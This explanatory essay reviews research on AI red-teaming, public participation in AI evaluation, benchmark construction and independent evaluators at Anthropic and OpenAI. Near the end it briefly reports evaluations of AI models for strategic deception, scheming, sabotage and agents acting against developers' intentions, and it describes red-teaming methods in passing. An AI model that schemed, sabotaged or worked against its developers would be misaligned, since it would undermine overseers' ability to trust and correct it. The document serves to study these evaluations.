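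Testers can get closer to ordinary use by trying innocent requests. In a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, a request for a picture of people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. This shows that users can run into harm without looking for it, but it doesn't show how often they do. In the Siegel interview, Singh had suggested that consistent red-teaming might also measure how frequently problems occur. The 2025 study, however, cautions against assuming that red-teaming data represent failure rates in normal use. David, another academic auditor, proposed anticipating possible problems before release, then studying what happens to real users afterwards.

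### AI safety without two sides

The focus on attackers is connected to a wider disagreement about AI safety. Singh and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, including unfairness, invasions of privacy and false information as well as help with making weapons. They object to treating AI and society as opponents, which they see in both warnings about human extinction and everyday talk of AI as a threat to jobs. They call the relationship "co-constitutive" because people build AI from existing knowledge and social practices, and AI then changes how people live.

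This is a useful correction for harms such as stereotyping, which a model can learn from society and pass back to it. It addresses fears of catastrophe less well, because a system whose origins are entirely social could still help someone build a weapon.

The study also found that experts concerned with security, disinformation or weapons paid more attention to broad methods such as simulation than experts concerned with ordinary users did. The RAND Corporation, for example, had teams play attackers planning a biological attack and compared the plans made with and without a language model. The finding complicates the criticism, because thinking about an adversary had encouraged some of the wider practice that Singh and colleagues recommend. They suggest that the older methods may be easier to adapt to attackers, and urge people who study everyday harms to borrow from safety engineering as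 well.

### What happens after a test

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming is not a formal accountability mechanism. Much therefore depends on what a company does with the findings. The company first has to measure how widespread a problem is, because a single bad answer rarely persuades anyone to change a policy. It then has to fix the problem, which can be harder than repairing ordinary software. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era, which observers widely blamed on a hidden fix for bias that added diversity to users' requests.

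Companies rarely told outside testers what had changed as a result of their work. Some contracted testers also chose not to raise a safety issue with the company, so that they could speak about it publicly later without breaking their confidentiality agreement.

Several interviewees wanted companies to publish more of their findings. Singh and colleagues see the case for this but note that publication can help attackers and may tempt companies to run easier tests. They point to coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which the finder gives the system's owner time to fix a flaw before making it public. One interviewee proposed that governments and foundations pay red-teamers so that they depend less on developers. Vaughan found this kind of dependence in NASA's safety office.

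Zuri, another student at DEF CON, valued the chance to change who has power over AI but worried that companies were "just harvesting data". Singh and colleagues share part of this concern. Public events usually let people test a finished system but give them no say in whether or how a company should build it. This limit is also relevant to the kinds of public feedback discussed in *Experimental Publics*.

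Their most original proposal is a "reasonable expectation of safety", adapted from the reasonable expectation of privacy. A person who experiences harm had such an expectation if they expected to be safe and the public, after discussion, would consider that expectation reasonable. Using the system in line with its usage policy, for example, can show that the person expected to be safe.

The study illustrates this with the case of Jake Moffatt, who booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

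Moffatt established the harm without a red team, and he had a forum that could order a remedy. Singh and colleagues hope developers will use such experiences much earlier, while still designing a system. Their two questions are a promising start, but they leave open who would organize the public discussion or make a developer follow its conclusions. The usage-policy example is also risky because companies write those policies. An airline could add a line telling customers not to rely on its chatbot, then argue that anyone who did had no reason to expect a correct answer.

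## Public participation and benchmarks, 2025 to 2026

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, published in February 2025, left open who would organize a public discussion of AI harms. In *Experimental Publics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on April 8, 2025, Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin returned to the public's role. The essay comes from the same project and draws on 28 interviews, but the views are the three authors' own. It discusses why the public should take part at all, whereas the February report is mostly about how to test a model.

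### What the public is for

The essay starts from an American argument of the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought that no citizen could know enough to have a useful opinion on every public question, so experts should do most of the governing. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that research is work for experts, but wanted ordinary people to judge what the findings meant for their shared concerns. He thought a public forms when people notice that the same problem affects them, rather than being a fixed body of citizens.

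The few companies that can spend billions of dollars on a model closely resemble Lippmann's government by experts, yet many now invite public feedback, which is closer to Dewey's view. Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin call the people who respond "experimental publics", temporary groups that form around an organized evaluation when the stakes are high and facts are hard to separate from values. Unlike citizen science volunteers, who usually have a settled role, these groups have to work out their role, and how much authority their judgments carry, as they go along.

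Such groups can give two kinds of feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system, and deliberative feedback is part of public oversight. Suppose a chatbot tells a tester that people from her neighborhood are bad credit risks. As instrumental feedback, the developer adds that answer to a dataset and trains the model to avoid it. As deliberative feedback, the answer might start a discussion about whether banks should use chatbots in lending at all. The essay places the Adversarial Nibbler challenge near the instrumental end, the Greenwood event near the deliberative end, and the DEF CON contest in between.

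Companies have mostly wanted instrumental participation, as in three cases where the public helped write rules for systems that companies controlled. Researchers at Google DeepMind held small focus groups with people from underrepresented communities. Anthropic collected public suggestions for its "constitution", the written principles it uses in training. OpenAI paid for projects that turned people's views into "value cards" for developers.

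The paper treats neither kind of feedback as better. But instrumental feedback is poorly suited to harms that occur without any malfunction. The paper's best example is the artists' campaign against image generators. Artists have sued, publicly shamed companies and "poisoned" their own pictures to spoil them as training data. They object that developers took their work without consent or payment, a complaint that improving a model's outputs would not resolve.

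The example is slightly awkward for the essay because the artists organized themselves and did not need an evaluation event. People learned and reflected at the organized events, but the essay gives no case in which their discussions changed a company's decision. One person at Greenwood found the event too advanced for beginners and compared it to giving "caviar to a baby". Samantha, a risk expert who helped organize a community event, thought people do not care about the details of AI design and "just want to be protected", which is close to Lippmann's view. The essay also leaves open whether such gatherings produce lasting community interests.

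*Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* is less hopeful about the trend. It argues that AI companies favor participation they can easily absorb over deliberation and dissent, and that contributors give up their time, labor, attention and data. Zuri, the student at DEF CON, expressed the same worry about "harvesting". If the paper is right, the two kinds of feedback may compete, since a company that already gets useful data from the public has less reason to host a debate about its power.

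### Exercises with a public partner

One way around this is for a public body to run the event. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose this and cite Singh and colleagues among those who have urged developers to involve outsiders. They describe three exercises from 2024, all involving the nonprofit Humane Intelligence:

- In the first, run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, any adult living in the United States could enroll, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers.
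- The second took place at a security conference in October 2024. The organizers chose testers from the 30 best performers in the first exercise and had them test models and office software from four owners. The testers also judged whether a federal list of AI risks was any use as a guide.
- The third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

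These designs usefully extend the February report's ideas. A meal planner has a definite purpose and users, so a harmful answer is easier to recognize. Asking testers to criticize the risk categories gives them some say in what counts as a failure. Open entry followed by selection also partly addresses the objection of Zhì, the governance expert who distrusted results from people "off the street".

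The evidence is limited, though, because the paper is short and reports few results. Several of its authors also work for Humane Intelligence. The owners in the second exercise had applied to take part, and Kennedy and colleagues describe no way to make them fix what the testers found.

*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* draws on work in health care, policing and social media to dispute Zhì's assumption that participation reduces rigor. It lists five parts of a quantitative evaluation that the public can improve: equipoise (real uncertainty beforehand about which option is better), explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation. People who live with a system may know that a study is measuring the wrong thing. At the ration shops in Delhi, for example, anyone whose fingerprints had failed could have said that a column was missing.

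### From a field of work to a score

A current project in Singh's program, Data & Society's *AI on the Ground*, also concerns measurement. It studies how people make benchmarks, which turn complex fields into datasets, tasks, prompts, metrics and standards. Its main question is how evaluation can stay accountable to the expertise and settings that give a benchmark result its meaning.

People who build a medical advice benchmark, for example, have to choose which conditions to include, reduce each consultation to a question, word that question, and decide how to mark the answers and what score is good enough. A doctor seeing the same patient might ask something else before answering, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

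A second project, on AI in science, Singh's newest subject, follows researchers in their laboratories. It examines standards of evidence, as well as how scientists who work with AI tools use their expertise and teach judgment to newcomers. Data & Society intends to turn the results into practical help for funders and research institutions. Its descriptions of both projects include research questions but no findings.

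In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on a related subject. They interviewed 22 people who make or reuse the datasets of hostile prompts that researchers use to test models. They mainly found that these people define harm through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, and often overlook who will use the model and where.

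Some choices were quite personal. One participant dropped 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them. Another focused on illegal suggestions because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. Nineteen of the 22 tested single prompts rather than longer conversations, and none had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming.

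This supports what Singh and colleagues say about domain and cultural expertise, and it comes from people with no obvious reason to agree with them. One participant asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would harm his eyes. The model replied sarcastically in English that he would inevitably ruin his sight, but told him in Chinese not to worry. A tester who read only one of those languages would have missed the contrast. However, 15 of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three people from industry agreed to take part, so the study is better evidence about academic datasets than about testing inside companies.

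It also makes the call for more human judgment look hard to meet. One participant had run a competition that produced more than 2 million interactions, far too many for people to read. Researchers in this position use another AI model to judge the interactions, so the results depend partly on what that model classifies as harmful.

### The case for standardized tests

Other people can repeat standardized technical tests and compare the results, which are large advantages over a public workshop. These tests work particularly well for measuring hacking ability. Suppose evaluators build 100 practice networks and hide a file in each. One model retrieves 20 of the files and its successor retrieves 60. Another laboratory can run the same test. Whether a model retrieved a file is hard to dispute, so asking the public what counts as success would add almost nothing.

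Evaluation bodies depend on this kind of consistency. In July 2026 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page recorded an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The assessment compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with its own pre-release versions. Changing the method between models would have made the comparison hard to interpret. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

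Repeatability is harder when someone has to interpret the answer. A participant in the dataset study found that a widely used AI judge could give different scores to the same prompt. Participants were also unsure how to count bomb-making instructions that were wrong or fictional, even though almost everyone agrees that a model should not explain how to build a bomb. The hacking test is such a favorable case because it uses a hidden file, which avoids the need for interpretation.

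Even a perfect hacking score measures only what a model can do. The model's effects also depend on who gets access to it and how well potential victims defend themselves. A hospital with one overworked technician and old software is in more danger than a bank with a security team, even though the model's score is the same. *Reality Check* similarly distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from its longer-term effects, which call for methods that consider more context.

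METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, already considers more than the model itself to some extent. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of misalignment, the risk that AI agents working inside the leading AI companies will act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

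A sociotechnical study could add fieldwork with the employees who supervise those agents. It might record how often they read a warning before dismissing it, and whether a run of harmless warnings makes them less careful, as safe landings did at NASA. That would complement METR's tests, because a safeguard that works in a test may fail if employees don't have time to use it.

### The people who do the testing

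Research on red teams suggests that such fieldwork would have much to study. The essay on testing as labor that cites Metcalf and Singh has since changed its title and was revised in January 2026. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red-teamers with the content moderators who remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the work. Red-teamers may also have to think like a harasser or a trafficker, which can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics.

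This extends Singh's question about who does the testing to how testing affects the testers. Those effects also matter at public events, where volunteers get only the support that organizers choose to offer. Gillespie and colleagues warn that if nobody uses the on-call therapists, organizers may assume nobody needed help. Their essay is an argument rather than an empirical study, and they acknowledge that there is little direct research on red-teamers' mental health.

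In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. Several described the work as mentally exhausting, with little support from their employers. A woman at one company said managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. Much of the evidence for this shift comes from her account.

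The study's main finding is that organizations weaken red-teaming in three ways. They resist findings that would be burdensome to act on, let testers become too familiar with the system, and aim for the minimum that regulators will accept. In one project, testers broke into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. Furious leaders ordered the testers to stop, and one tester recalled that the leaders wanted the defending team to win. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, so that regulators would target another company.

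These accounts strongly support Singh and colleagues' view that red teams should examine the organization as well as the model. They also resemble Vaughan's account of NASA. But they suggest that better methods will achieve little if managers do not want to hear the results.

Two of the interviews complicate the case for outside expertise and public control. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but their standard questionnaires confused or dissatisfied users when an AI system delivered them. Experts in a field may not know how people will behave with a machine. Another expert tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms that government agencies had helped compile. A public body may therefore have its own reasons for defining harm a certain way, and its involvement in an exercise like Kennedy's does not ensure that the public has a say.

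Ren and colleagues recruited partly through referrals, and some of their interviewees were university researchers, so the study can't show how common these problems are in China or elsewhere. It does explain why an evaluator might want independence from the company.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have recently let some outsiders participate more in evaluation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which meant that the company being tested published the results.

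On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share everything relevant to safety, so evaluators will examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

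The table applies Bovens's test of actor and forum to these arrangements. This application is new and does not come from Singh or his co-authors.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish? | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI, for confidential information |
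| Who can compel change? | The announced terms give METR no such power | The announced terms give the assessors no such power |

Both arrangements separate the actor from the forum better than a company's own report does. The evaluators can ask questions and pass judgment in public, and bad publicity counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition. In the earlier restaurant example, METR would be an inspector who can enter the kitchen and publish a report but cannot close the restaurant. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can penalize the bank.

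On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let the company remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

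Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that much of the supporting evidence is redacted, but they cannot check the reasoning. This matters because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Experimental Publics* cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that reasonably competent people must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately. A redacted report can only partly meet that standard because the public has to trust the evaluator's judgment.

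That is closer to Lippmann's idea of democracy than to Dewey's, because the evaluators are experts who report to the public. Neither company has announced a comparable role for people its systems have harmed. Someone who lost money because of a chatbot's bad answer, as Jake Moffatt did, would still have to go to a court or tribunal.
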